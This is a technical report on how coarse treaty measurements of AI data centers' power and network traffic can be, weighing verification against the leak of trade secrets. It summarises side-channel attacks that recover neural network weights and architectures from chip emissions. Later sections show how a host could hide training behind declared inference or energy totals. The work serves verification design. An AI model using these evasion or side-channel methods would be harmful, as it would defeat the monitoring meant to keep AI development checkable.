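# How coarse can treaty measurements of AI data centers be? Reporting intervals, meter placement and what each choice hides or reveals

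## What the meters record and what a treaty would ask of them

An AI data center is a building that holds thousands of specialized chips and the power, network and cooling equipment they need. Companies use these buildings to train large AI models and run them for users. Several groups of researchers have proposed how states might agree to limit this work and check each other's compliance. Most of their proposals start from the chips, because inspectors can count them and training a large model takes thousands of them for months. Chips also draw power and exchange data, and meters can record both. The verifier is the party that reads the meters, and the host is the state or company whose data center has them installed.

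The verifier wants to know what the chips are doing, but the host fears that the same record would show a rival how it trains its models. A host that complies has as much to lose from this as one that cheats. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) calls this the transparency-security tradeoff, because states believe that the openness that demonstrates compliance also makes them less secure. It describes the tradeoff as the central political challenge for some of the agreements it examines. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that arms-control verification has always had to avoid leaking security secrets and, to a lesser extent, trade secrets. AI companies hold many of both, including algorithms and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

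So the host asks for less detail. It may offer totals over hours instead of readings every second, one meter for a whole hall instead of one per rack, or a meter that cannot take readings faster than an agreed limit. These are all forms of coarsening, which means reducing the detail of a measurement in time or space before the verifier sees it. A coarser record exposes less, but the verifier can answer fewer questions with it, and simple arithmetic can largely show which questions become unanswerable first.

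### Where a meter can sit

Every meter has a metering boundary, the set of equipment whose combined draw or traffic it records. Boundaries range from a single chip, which usually reports its own power use through a built-in counter, to the whole site, metered at the cable that feeds it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) sorts the options by how fast a meter can read and how far the verifier has to trust the host.

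| Position | What the reading covers | Typical speed | Who controls the meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter inside the chip | One chip | About 1 reading a second | The host, because the counter is part of its hardware |
| Probe on a chip's power cables | One chip and its board | Up to 10 million a second | The verifier, if the host lets it inside the server |
| Server | A few chips plus ordinary processors | Depends on the device | The verifier, with one device per server |
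| Rack | Several servers | About 10 a second | The verifier |
| Hall or site feed | Every rack, and often the cooling plant | About 10 a second | The verifier |

The chip counter is the cheapest instrument on this list and the hardest to trust, since the party under suspicion controls the hardware that produces the number. An external meter avoids that problem. A technician can clamp one onto an input cable in an existing building, and the verifier can seal it to reveal tampering. But in the arrangement that Kimpson and colleagues study, the verifier picks the meter's specification while the host controls everything behind it, including which jobs run and when, what other equipment shares the feed, and whether a battery sits between the chips and the meter. A meter also records only the current that flows through it. Baker and colleagues say inspectors may have to look for hidden power cables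 and unmetered backup generators.

Metering farther from the chips takes less equipment but gives less precise readings. According to Baker and colleagues, a few standard electricity meters could cover a whole data center, whereas precise readings for each chip might require redesigned servers and thousands of small devices, one between each chip and its power supply. But site meters also count the power used by switches, ordinary processors and cooling. The verifier has to estimate that share and subtract it, which introduces error.

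A power meter records a series of readings in watts. These readings don't identify the model, the customer or the code being run. They also can't be used on their own to work out how much computation took place, because a chip's utilization, the share of its theoretical speed that it achieves, ranges from below 1% to around 90% depending on the job and how well engineers have tuned it. Baker and colleagues call this a core problem in converting energy into operations.

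Network meters are either counters or taps. A counter records only how much data crossed a link. A tap copies the data itself, or a random sample of it, for later analysis, so it could expose what the host most wants to protect. Links between individual chips move data at terabytes per second, and links between servers at about 100 gigabytes per second. Baker and colleagues estimate that at these speeds a single tap that kept everything would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less. A tap therefore has to sample or summarize the data even if a treaty doesn't require it.

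The host has reason to distrust the devices, because a sensor could conceal a function for espionage or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same simple, openly published designs. They also suggest that the host keep the devices off the internet, scan them and take apart a random sample. Inspectors could then read the logs on site with the host's staff watching, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear facilities.

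### The rhythm of a training run

To train a model, chips pass a batch of data through it, measure how wrong the output is, and calculate how each weight should change to reduce the error. Together, these changes are called the gradient. In a large run, thousands of chips do this at once on different shares of the data, and they have to pool their gradients before the next step can begin. In each step, the chips draw close to full power while they compute and noticeably less while they exchange results.

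This rhythm is the iteration cadence. Kimpson and colleagues take their cadence figures from a model that Ko and Zhu built in 2025 to study the effect of AI training on electricity grids. The cadence ranges from 0.5 to 1.5 cycles per second (hertz, Hz), the computing phase fills 55 to 80% of each cycle, and power draw falls by roughly 30% during synchronization. Fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to some purpose, has a slower cadence of 0.3 to 0.7 Hz.

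The swing is visible from outside because the chips in a large machine pause together, so their individual swings add up. When Kimpson and colleagues ran training on a single Nvidia A100, which had no other chips to wait for, its power draw of about 370 watts varied by only a few watts over the cycle. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite the training of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, during which synchronized changes across many chips shifted the data center's draw by tens of megawatts at once.

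The cadence also varies. Each step finishes only when the slowest chip does, so one overheating processor or congested link can slow the entire run, sometimes by tens of percent and for anything from seconds to hours. Over a day, temperature changes alone shift the speed by another 1 or 2%.

Inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, usually draws power less regularly than training. The chips first read the user's prompt in a short burst of heavy computing and then generate the answer piece by piece. Serving software adds and removes requests at every step, so power draw fluctuates over a broad range of frequencies, with no single one dominating. However, servers that only read prompts, or bulk jobs with no users waiting, can produce a pattern regular enough to resemble training.

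The cycle itself is so well documented that grid operators treat it as an engineering problem, but the exact contrast a hall meter would record between the two kinds of load is still a prediction. Ko and Zhu drew their parameters from published measurements but could not test the model quantitatively, because companies do not publish facility-scale power records. Kimpson and colleagues built the inference half from the published behavior of serving systems and have not checked it against real traces.

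### Sampling rate, integration window and reporting interval

Three settings determine how much of that rhythm the verifier sees. The sampling rate is how many readings the meter takes per second. The integration window is the time over which it averages each reading. The reporting interval is the time covered by each figure the verifier receives.

A hypothetical hall draws 10 megawatts for 0.6 seconds while its chips compute, then 7 megawatts for 0.4 seconds while they synchronize, and repeats this cycle at a cadence of exactly 1 Hz. A meter with a sampling rate of 10 Hz and an integration window of 0.1 seconds, aligned with the cycle, returns six readings of 10 megawatts and four of 7 every second, so the cycle is easy to see. If the window is one second instead, the meter still returns ten readings a second, but each is 8.8 megawatts. An hourly reporting interval also hides the cycle,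 even with the 0.1-second window, because the meter combines its 36,000 readings into a single figure of 8.8 megawatt-hours, the same figure it would report for a hall drawing a steady 8.8 megawatts.

A clause that promised "one-second data" would therefore be too vague. It could mean one snapshot per second or one average per second, and the two produce different errors.

Snapshots go wrong through sampling. A meter that takes *f*ₛ readings per second can follow rhythms only up to half that rate, a limit that engineers call the Nyquist frequency. A faster rhythm of frequency *f* turns up at a false, lower frequency:

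apparent frequency = |*f* − *k* · *f*ₛ|, where *k* is the whole number that makes the result smallest.

A meter that takes one snapshot per second records a training run's 0.9 Hz power swing as a 0.1 Hz swing, with one rise and fall every ten seconds. In the hypothetical hall, where power cycles at exactly 1 Hz, every snapshot lands on the same point of the cycle, so the meter shows a constant 10 megawatts or a constant 7, depending on when it samples. Some meters have an anti-alias filter, which removes fast variation before the meter samples it. If the filter is sharp, the verifier can't detect the cycle but won't mistake it for a slower one.

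Averages go wrong by cancellation. If the window takes in a whole cycle, the peak fills the trough. For a meter that averages over *τ* seconds, a rhythm of frequency *f* keeps only this share of its original size:

|sin(π*fτ*) / (π*fτ*)|

The share falls to zero whenever *fτ* is a whole number, so a one-second window erases a 1 Hz rhythm, and no later analysis can recover it. The formula gives the following shares across the range of training cadences.

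| Integration window | 0.5 Hz rhythm | 0.9 Hz rhythm | 1 Hz rhythm | 1.5 Hz rhythm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | over 99% | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| 0.5 seconds | 90% | 70% | 64% | 30% |
| 1 second | 64% | 11% | 0% | 21% |

These shares describe the height of the swing. A signal's power is proportional to the square of its height, so at the 11% in the bottom row, a 0.9 Hz rhythm loses about 99% of its power. This agrees with the hundredfold drop that Kimpson and colleagues found in simulation. Their detector needs windows of half a second or less and readings at about 2 Hz or faster.

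An hourly total is also an average, taken over 3,600 seconds. It preserves less than one part in ten thousand of the swing in a 1 Hz rhythm, however fast the meter samples internally. A load that rises and falls once a day keeps 99.7% of its swing in hourly figures. Long reporting intervals therefore make some treaty questions much harder to answer and barely affect others.

### What a treaty would ask

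A treaty might first require checking whether the host has stayed under a limit on total computation. Scher and Thiergart base much of their analysis on one such limit, a ceiling on the computation that may go into any one training run. They chose it because it is simple to state and regulators already use such thresholds, but they expect it to become a poorer measure of danger as algorithms improve. To check compliance, the verifier estimates all the computation the known chips did, subtracts what the host can show was permitted, and determines whether the remainder is large enough for a forbidden run. Both they and Baker and colleagues call this method compute accounting. Energy readings can help estimate the total. Drafters need to use the phrase "compute cap" carefully, because Baker and colleagues use it for a limit on the computing power a party may own. Verifying that limit requires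 a search for hidden chips but no record of what the declared ones do.

Checking whether a hall is switched off is simpler. Baker and colleagues list a pause among the emergency measures a verifier might demand while investigating a suspected violation. Scher and Thiergart consider shutdown for emergencies and transitions, and think a verifier could confirm it from the data center's power draw and knowledge of any on-site generators. They rate the method as highly feasible within a year. However, a shutdown could interrupt valuable or even critical work, and in a shared building it could also stop ordinary computing that has nothing to do with the treaty.

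If a treaty restricts the development of new models but not the use of existing ones, inspectors also need to know whether a hall declared for inference is in fact training a model. Kimpson and colleagues set up this test with a facility that either serves users as declared or secretly runs training instead. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power draw or chip utilization can settle the question against a determined state, which might accept training that runs 20% slower to make it look like inference. They are more hopeful about limits on network bandwidth that let small groups of chips, 128 for example, exchange data freely within the group but only slowly with the rest of the hall.

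The hardest question is whether anyone has made an undeclared run. Baker and colleagues distinguish two cases. If the run uses known chips, there should be some sign of it: the declared work seems oddly slow, the chips use more power than that work requires, or the pattern of their power use does not match it. If the run is in a secret building, no meter at a declared site will record it, however often that meter takes readings. For that case, both teams mainly propose tracking chips from the factory onward, with whistleblowers and intelligence agencies as a further check.

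Harack and colleagues treat all of this as regulation of data-center computation. They judge that such rules could not be verified if states adopted them today, but could be after five years of serious work on purpose-built verification hardware and a data center that both sides have checked. They deliberately assume a hard case, in which developers can spread training over many small sites and treaties cover military and intelligence work.

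To protect secrets, the proposals favor physical measurements, which reveal less than code does. An inspector could answer nearly every question above by reading a host's code, but Scher and Thiergart warn that in some futures this code, with the models it contains, would rank with the location of nuclear weapons among a government's most sensitive information. A power trace can be recorded without seeing the code, but it is easier to fake. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose letting an inspector review the code once while recording the power draw of an approved job, then compare later readings with that baseline. If the host negotiates for readings too coarse to tell one job from another, the baseline is worthless, and the verifier will probably ask for more access to the code.

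## What a rival could learn at each time scale

The secrets a host wants to keep from a rival show up in measurements at different time scales. A model's internal design shows in variations that last microseconds, while growth in a company's computing capacity takes months to appear. A drafter who knows the time scale for each secret can tell which ones a given reporting interval would protect.

### Faster than a second: the design of the model

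A side channel is an unintended physical trace of a computation, such as heat, radio emissions or a change in power draw. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026) reports that attackers have used side channels to extract a neural network's architecture (its layers and their sizes), its weights, and the inputs users give it.

Recovering a model's weights requires by far the fastest readings. In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues recovered weights from two small Nvidia chips of the kind used in cameras and drones. They removed the heatsink, put an electromagnetic probe beside the capacitors that feed the chip, and took 10 billion samples a second. Below 5 billion, they could not detect the signal that leaks the weights. They guessed a weight, predicted how the chip's emissions would vary if the guess were right, and compared the prediction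 with up to 20 million recordings. The attacker must already know the architecture and the inputs. Extracting each weight took five or six minutes after days of recording, so at that pace one such setup would need about four million years for a model with 400 billion weights. The work can be split among many machines, but the fastest probe proposed for treaty use takes 10 million readings a second, which is 500 times too slow to detect the leak.

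Lower sampling rates can still reveal a network's architecture. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) held a $3 magnetic sensor within millimeters of a graphics chip's power cable and took 47,000 readings a second. A chip runs a network as a sequence of operations and idles briefly between them, so the signal drops sharply at each boundary. The team trained one model to label the operations and others to estimate each layer's dimensions, then adjusted the estimates so that every layer's output fitted the next layer's input. The labels were 96.8% accurate, and the recovered sequence of operations matched exactly for 40 of 64 test networks. Most of these networks were image recognizers far smaller than today's language models, and the attack worked best when the team could train it on the same type of chip. They warned that a slower sensor would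 miss the shortest operations.

A rival that already has a set of candidate models can manage with much less. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) read a chip's own power and temperature counters seven times a second for two minutes while it answered requests. Their classifier identified which of four families of published language models was running with an average accuracy of 89%. Within one family, it always identified the number of attention heads, the parallel units in each layer that relate the words of a text to each other. But it had only eight language models to choose from, and the team had recorded each one 100 times beforehand. An attack like this can recognize a model the rival already has but can't reconstruct a new one.

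Few published power attacks on machine-learning models have targeted the graphics chips that fill AI data centers. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra, 2025) lists fifteen attacks, only two of them on graphics chips. Both read the chip's own power counter, and neither recovered any weights. Some of the more worrying results come from ordinary processors. *TranScope* (2026), for example, reports that a processor's power draw differed by 2.6 to 4.5% depending on whether a text had been in a small model's training data.

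Putting treaty probes on individual chips would allow these leaks. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe to one Nvidia H200 to distinguish training from inference and from work unrelated to AI. They recorded 10 million readings a second but found most of the AI signal below 20,000 hertz. Their classifier did almost as well when they reduced the data 256-fold, to about 39,000 readings a second, which is close to the rate at which Maia and colleagues recovered network layouts. Nobody has shown that such a probe could recover the layout of a large language model, but a host could not rely on the sampling rate alone to prevent it.

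*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests another approach, in which inspectors first record the host's permitted work and later flag anything that looks different. The test took about 200,000 readings a second on one H200. The library of recordings would itself need protection, because it is the kind of catalog that the attack by Chaudhuri and colleagues requires. Kimpson also cites earlier studies that identified jobs on supercomputers from their power signatures, though the operators in those studies were not trying to hide anything.

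Meters on racks and halls avoid most of this. At ten readings a second, they can't track power changes faster than 5 Hz, and each one measures the combined draw of many chips.

### Seconds: how the run is engineered

Ten readings a second still show much about how the host runs its training. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recorded the power of individual chips every 0.1 seconds during 1,788 fine-tuning runs, mostly on groups of four chips, and 405 runs in which a model served requests. In the fine-tuning traces, power first settles on two flat levels while the software loads, and then the repeating steps begin. Each step contains several smaller ones, because the software processes its batch of data in pieces and updates the model only after the last piece. Within each piece, power rises in a short burst during the forward pass, in which the model produces its output,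 and then comes the longer backward pass, which computes the gradient.

The traces also show checkpoints, when the software saves a copy of the model in case something fails. Computing mostly stops during a save, and power falls close to the level of an idle chip. Someone reading the traces could therefore time the steps, count the pieces in each, and see how often the host saves a checkpoint.

During serving, power use also follows a repeating pattern when the number of requests in progress is fixed. The pattern's period is close to the average time a request takes, which depends largely on the length of the answers. A company might not want a competitor to know how long its answers to customers are or how quickly it produces them.

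Power records of larger training runs can also reveal bottlenecks. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (2025) contains a power record of eight servers training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Power draw dropped on all eight at once at regular intervals, in a square-wave pattern. It also dipped on single servers while the others kept computing, probably because the chips in those servers were waiting for results from elsewhere. A meter on each server would therefore help a rival see where the host's system loses time, but on a meter that covers thousands of servers, one server's dip is too small to notice.

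The hall meter still shows the time per step and any interruption that affects the whole run. Kimpson and colleagues note that the step time depends on the size of the model, the size of the batch, the way engineers divide the work among chips, the network and the hardware. No one could infer all of these from a single step time, but changes in it are easier to interpret. If steps become 10% faster and stay that way, the host has probably improved its software. If the run stops abruptly and resumes half an hour later, something probably broke, and a series of such stops reveals the host's failure rate.

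### What one step gives away

The step time is more useful to a rival who combines it with a guess about the hardware. Suppose a rival knows that 100,000 chips are working on a single run and sees their power rise and fall once a second. The swing would be hard to miss. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) puts it at 66.7 megawatts for 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, assuming that every chip drops from full power to idle at each synchronization.

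The rival also assumes that each chip achieves 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, averaged over the whole step. That is about 40% of the H100's theoretical speed in the number format commonly used for training. The work in one step is then

100,000 chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second × 1 second = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations.

A widely used rule puts the cost of training at about six operations per parameter for every token, a token being a word or part of one. Two of the six are the multiplication and addition in the forward pass. The other four come from the backward pass, which needs twice as much matrix arithmetic. With *N* for the number of active parameters, meaning those the model uses for any one token, and *B* for the number of tokens in a step,

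6 × *N* × *B* ≈ 4 × 10¹⁹, so *N* × *B* ≈ 6.7 × 10¹⁸.

If the rival guesses that the host processes 16 million tokens per step, it would estimate that the model has about 400 billion active parameters. But the record determines only the product of *N* and *B*, so other guesses fit it equally well.

| Guessed tokens per step | Active parameters that fit | Tokens used in a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
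| 4 million | 1.7 trillion | 31 trillion |
| 16 million | 420 billion | 124 trillion |
| 64 million | 104 billion | 498 trillion |

A fourfold error in the guess produces a fourfold error in the estimated model size. Outside knowledge can narrow the range. For example, a rival who doubts that the host could find 498 trillion tokens to train on would rule out the last row. The estimates are also proportional to the assumed chip speed, so if the chips run at half that speed, every parameter count in the table halves.

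The rival still needs the step time to work this out. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* considers steps that last one to ten seconds, and a ten-second step would make the product ten times larger than a one-second step would. Hourly totals hide the step time. The hall performs about 1.4 × 10²³ operations in an hour whether it takes 3,600 one-second steps or 360 ten-second steps, and the energy total can be the same in both cases.

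Even with hourly reporting, a rival can do a similar calculation for the whole run. Over 90 days the operations add up to about 3.1 × 10²⁶. Dividing by six gives 5.2 × 10²⁵ for the number of active parameters times the number of tokens in the run. A rival who can guess how much data the host used in total can then estimate the model's size without measuring individual steps. Hourly reporting therefore protects the batch size and the engineering of each step much better than it protects the size of the model.

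### Minutes to months: what the host is working on

Figures reported every few minutes no longer show steps, but they do show jobs starting and stopping. How clearly a job stands out depends on its size and on how much of the reporting interval it fills. For a job shorter than the interval,

rise in the average = number of chips × extra power per chip × (length of job ÷ length of interval).

A ten-minute experiment on 1,000 idle chips would add 0.67 megawatts to the 10 megawatts a hall already draws, assuming 667 watts per chip, as in the 66.7-megawatt swing. At least one five-minute figure would rise by the full 6.7%. If the experiment fell within a single hour, the hourly figure would rise by only 1.1%, and a change in the weather could raise cooling power by as much.

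Whether a rival could count the host's experiments also depends on how many run at once. Su, Du and Wang (2026), in *Grid Demand Flexibility Assessment of AI Data Centers*, used one day of job records from a computing cluster run by the Chinese company Alibaba to estimate the cluster's power use. The day included 7,828 jobs, or about 27 for every five minutes, so few would stand out individually. Averaging the one-second power profile over 5, 15 and 60 minutes, intervals that grid planners use, removed the rapid fluctuations but kept the daily trend and the main peaks. Even an hourly record therefore shows when the cluster is busy. If a hall ran only a few large experiments a day, five-minute figures might reveal each one, including those the host abandoned.

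Over weeks, the record shows how long a large run lasts. A hall that stays near its maximum for three months and then drops has probably finished a large run, and a competitor might infer that a new model is coming.

Hourly totals can also reveal how efficiently the chips work. The hypothetical hall in the previous section drew 10 megawatts while computing and 7 while synchronizing, for an hourly total of 8.8 megawatt-hours. A rival who knows the two levels can solve for the share of time that the chips spend computing:

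(8.8 − 7) ÷ (10 − 7) = 0.6.

From the total, a rival could work out that the chips spend 40% of each step synchronizing, though not how long a step lasts. That percentage is a fair measure of how good the host's engineers are. To calculate it, the rival would need the two power levels from another source, such as chip specifications or a brief look at finer data, and at a real site it would first have to subtract cooling from the total.

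Monthly totals still show a rival that capacity is growing, because a new hall adds to the site's power draw for as long as it runs. Any reporting interval shorter than the life of the treaty would reveal some of this growth.

### Coarsening cannot favor one reader

Both sides might hope for a setting that blinds the spy and leaves the inspector's view intact. Information theory limits how far they can get. Let *X* be the detailed record, *Y* the coarser version that the verifier receives, *S* the host's secret and *A* the answer the treaty calls for. If the host or the meter derives *Y* from *X* alone, then

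*I*(*S*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*S*; *X*) and *I*(*A*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *X*).

Here *I*(*S*; *Y*) is the mutual information between *S* and *Y*, the average number of bits by which seeing *Y* reduces uncertainty about *S*. This formula, the data-processing inequality, means that processing a record cannot make it more informative about anything. The rule covers averaging, rounding, discarding readings and adding random noise, and it applies to both the verifier and the spy.

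Coarsening can therefore help only when the quantity the treaty checks differs from the one the host wants to hide, and when the coarsened data still contain what the check needs. Both conditions hold if the treaty limits a hall's monthly energy use and the host wants to hide its step time. Hourly totals add up to the same monthly figure as readings taken every tenth of a second, so the verifier can still check the limit without seeing individual steps.

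If a treaty sets a ceiling on the computation in any one training run and the host regards that amount as a secret, coarse records can't solve the problem, because the verifier needs the same number that the rival wants. A record too vague for the rival to learn that a run used about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations is also too vague for the verifier to compare the run with a ceiling close to that figure. The parties could agree to use a device that measures in detail and releases only a yes or no, but the rival would still learn which side of the ceiling the run was on.

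Telling training from inference is awkward because the most useful evidence that a hall is training, a rhythm in its power draw, is also the most useful evidence of how long its training steps last. Averaging the power readings over one second largely erases that rhythm for everyone.

The inequality doesn't determine how much information a given setting removes, which could be nearly all of it or none. It also compares two versions of one record, but a rival may have other evidence. A monthly total that reveals little on its own could become informative when combined with a good estimate of how many chips the site contains.

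### What outsiders can already see

For this reason, the host should count as a leak only what a rival couldn't have learned anyway. Rivals can already learn quite a lot about whole sites. Epoch AI, a research group, publishes estimates (2026) of the power capacity of the largest AI data centers, based partly on satellite images. Images of buildings, cooling equipment and electrical substations show roughly how much power a site could use, and repeated images show how quickly it is growing. The images reveal much less about how much of that capacity the host uses on a given day.

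Some operators publish their total power draw themselves. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (Nana Tchakoute and Tadonki, 2026) reproduces figures for several leading supercomputers from a public ranking, including 29.68 megawatts for El Capitan. That machine belongs to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where the United States uses it for nuclear-weapons simulations. So at least one government doesn't treat the total power of a sensitive machine as a secret, although one published number reveals far less than a continuous record.

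Grid companies may hold more detailed records. Jenkins (2026), in *Monitoring Oscillations from Large Data Centers*, describes two kinds of instrument for the US Department of Energy. Phasor measurement units, which many grid operators already use to track voltage, current and frequency at key points, detect slow oscillations from large data centers very well, but they filter the signal and so miss or distort fast ones. Point-on-wave recorders capture the full electrical waveform, including the fast oscillations, but produce so much data that utilities have trouble transmitting and storing it. The report that Jenkins summarizes recommends using both.

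A training rhythm of about one cycle a second is slow by these standards. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* places training steps of one to ten seconds in the same frequency range as the natural oscillations between regions of a large power grid. Grid operators already use phasor units to watch for those oscillations, so a utility with a suitable unit near a large data center could already have a record of its step time. The utility is normally in the host's own country, so a foreign rival would have to steal or buy the data. A host that refuses to give a verifier one-second readings should still check who else has them.

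The European Union collects energy figures from individual data centers but publishes only totals for each country and for the Union as a whole. Its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive covers data centers whose computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts, except those that serve only defense or civil protection. Each year, operators report figures to a European database, including the site's total energy use and the share that went to computing equipment. Under rules that the European Commission adopted in 2024, the Commission and the member state concerned can see each site's figures but must keep them confidential.

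A treaty that gave a foreign verifier even one energy total per site per year would thus disclose information that the EU does not publish. How much the host would lose depends on what the rival already knows. If the rival has a good satellite estimate of a site's capacity, confirming it tells the rival little. An annual total also reveals how heavily the host used the site, and hourly totals reveal the dates on which its large runs began and ended.

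## Checking compute caps and shutdowns from energy totals

To check a cap on total computation, a verifier must convert energy into operations but doesn't need to see the training steps that hourly totals hide. The calculation is short, but the host controls several of its inputs. Caps written in megawatt-hours and orders to switch off a hall avoid the conversion.

### From operations to gigawatt-hours

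Suppose a treaty forbids training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, and a site is full of Nvidia H100 chips. Nvidia lists the H100's top speed with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training, as 1,979 teraflops, or trillion operations a second. That figure relies on sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. Without it the speed is half as high, as the University of Tübingen's *H100* page explains, which leaves about 989 teraflops. If training achieves 40% of that, each chip performs

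989 × 10¹² × 0.40 ≈ 3.96 × 10¹⁴ operations per second,

and a run at the cap takes

10²⁶ ÷ (3.96 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2.53 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 70 million chip-hours.

The H100 itself draws up to 700 watts. To estimate the peak power of a whole site, Epoch AI multiplies the chips' rated power by 1.82 to cover the other server components, network switches and storage. It then multiplies by the ratio of the site's total power to the power of its computing equipment, which accounts for cooling. With a ratio of 1.1, each chip accounts for about 1.4 kilowatts, so the run uses

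70.2 million chip-hours × 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 98 million kilowatt-hours, or 98 gigawatt-hours (GWh).

A 100-megawatt site would hold about 71,000 of these chips and would use that much energy in 41 days.

Other reasonable assumptions change the 98 GWh estimate considerably. In an estimate that covers all AI chips sold, Epoch AI multiplies the chips' rated power by 2.5 instead of roughly 2, which would raise the total to 123 GWh. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, assumes 8-bit numbers and 50% of top speed to calculate how long H100s would take to reach the treaty's limits. Under those assumptions, each chip does 2.5 times as much work per hour, so the energy for 10²⁶ operations falls to 39 GWh.

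The treaty also has to define which operations count. Scher and Thiergart point out that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that a host declares as 10²⁵ operations may have taken 1.5 × 10²⁵. The power meter records the energy used for all the operations, including the repeats. A cap that counts only the operations the algorithm requires would therefore need a correction that can't be calculated from the meter readings.

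### Newer chips need less energy

Newer hardware uses far less energy to reach the same cap. According to Nvidia, a 100-megawatt site can hold 40,000 of its Rubin chips, which are now in full production. Their combined top speed for training is 160 exaflops (160 × 10¹⁸ operations a second) with 16-bit numbers, 700 with 8-bit numbers and 1,400 with 4-bit numbers. The table assumes that training runs at 40% of top speed in every case, which may be too high for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers.

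| Chip and number format | Energy for 10²⁶ operations | Time at a 100-megawatt site | Share of the cap that fits into one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 98 GWh | 41 days | 2.4% |
| H100, 8-bit | 49 GWh | 20 days | 4.9% |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 43 GWh | 18 days | 5.5% |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 9.9 GWh | 4.1 days | 24% |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 5.0 GWh | 2.1 days | 48% |

Inspectors who have counted the chips know their generation, but they can't tell from an energy total which number format the host used. On Rubin chips, the format alone changes the compute estimate almost ninefold. A cautious verifier would assume the host used whichever plausible training format takes the least energy per operation. An 8-bit format is plausible, since Scher and Thiergart cite a large 8-bit training run by Inflection AI in 2023. But under this cautious assumption, a host that uses 16-bit numbers will seem to have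 done several times more computation than it has.

One energy figure a year can be enough to rule out a forbidden run at a small site, even with a loose conversion from energy to operations. A site with 2 megawatts of H100s uses at most 17.5 GWh in a year, and the chips would need almost 20 GWh to reach 10²⁶ operations even at their full theoretical speed in 8-bit. The verifier must still add up the totals of all the host's small sites, because a run can be spread over several.

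The energy total is much weaker evidence for a large site. A hall that serves users around the clock at 100 megawatts uses more than 98 GWh every 41 days without training anything. The verifier then has to use compute accounting, which compares energy with job declarations over many periods.

### The reporting interval sets the delay

A run that uses 98 GWh shows up as 98 GWh whether the host reports 983 hourly figures or 41 daily ones. Shorter intervals don't make the estimate of the run's size more accurate. They determine how much of the run can take place before the verifier sees any of it:

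share of the cap that can pass unseen = reporting interval ÷ time the site needs to reach the cap.

At the H100 site, this share is 0.1% for hourly totals, 2.4% for daily totals and 73% for 30-day totals. With monthly reports, a run that began just after one report would be nearly three-quarters complete by the second and would finish before the third.

Daily totals would suit the H100 site but not every site a treaty might cover. A site using Rubin chips and 4-bit numbers could complete almost half of the training run in a day. A similar site ten times as large, drawing a gigawatt, could finish the run in five hours, before the daily total was reported.

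A lower cap, like a faster site, shortens the time needed to reach the cap. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, four of which set a strict cap on total training computation. One sets it at 10²⁴ operations, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. The 100-megawatt H100 site would need 410 days to reach 10²⁷ operations and less than ten hours to reach 10²⁴. A site of the same power using Rubin chips and 8-bit numbers would reach 10²⁴ in one hour.

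Energy totals have to be reported more often as the compute cap comes down. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a lower cap doesn't by itself weaken the monitoring of declared sites, because inspectors there can watch every chip. That may be true of the full set of cameras, inspectors and on-chip devices they have in mind, but it isn't true of energy totals. Caps may well come down as algorithms improve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that these improvements cut the computation needed for a given level of ability threefold each year.

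A drafter could therefore fix the maximum share of the cap that a site could use between reports, instead of fixing the interval. At 5%, the H100 site would report about every two days and a Rubin site using 4-bit numbers about every two and a half hours. Both intervals would still hide the training steps.

### What an energy total cannot rule out

So far the conversion has assumed a typical amount of energy per operation. A host that wanted to hide work would try to move that figure. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, work out how much hidden computation would fit behind an energy reading in that case. They start from a simple model of a chip's power draw:

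*P* = *r* × *F* + *P*₀,

where *P* is power in watts, *r* is the energy per operation, *F* is the number of operations per second, and *P*₀ is the overhead that the chip draws whether or not it computes.

The energy per operation depends on the number format, the values being multiplied, how far data travels inside the chip, and the supply voltage. The host controls all of these, and the meter doesn't measure them. Suppose power above the overhead doubles from 100 to 200 watts. The chip could be doing twice as many operations per second, or the same number at twice the energy each. If *r* can change freely from one moment to the next, every rise and dip in the record could have either explanation, so the shape of the record gives no information about the amount of computation beyond what the total gives. On this model, an hourly total is as good for checking a compute cap as a reading every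 tenth of a second.

The verifier is in a better position if the host declares its work and the verifier can confirm, by some separate method, that this work really ran. The remaining question is how much else ran alongside it. The verifier raises an alarm only if the energy exceeds the most that the declared work could honestly have used. The host can therefore do the declared work cheaply, keep overhead low, and spend the difference on hidden operations:

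hidden operations ≤ [(*r*ₕᵢ − *r*ₗₒ) × declared operations + Δ*E*₀] ÷ *r*꜀ₒᵥ.

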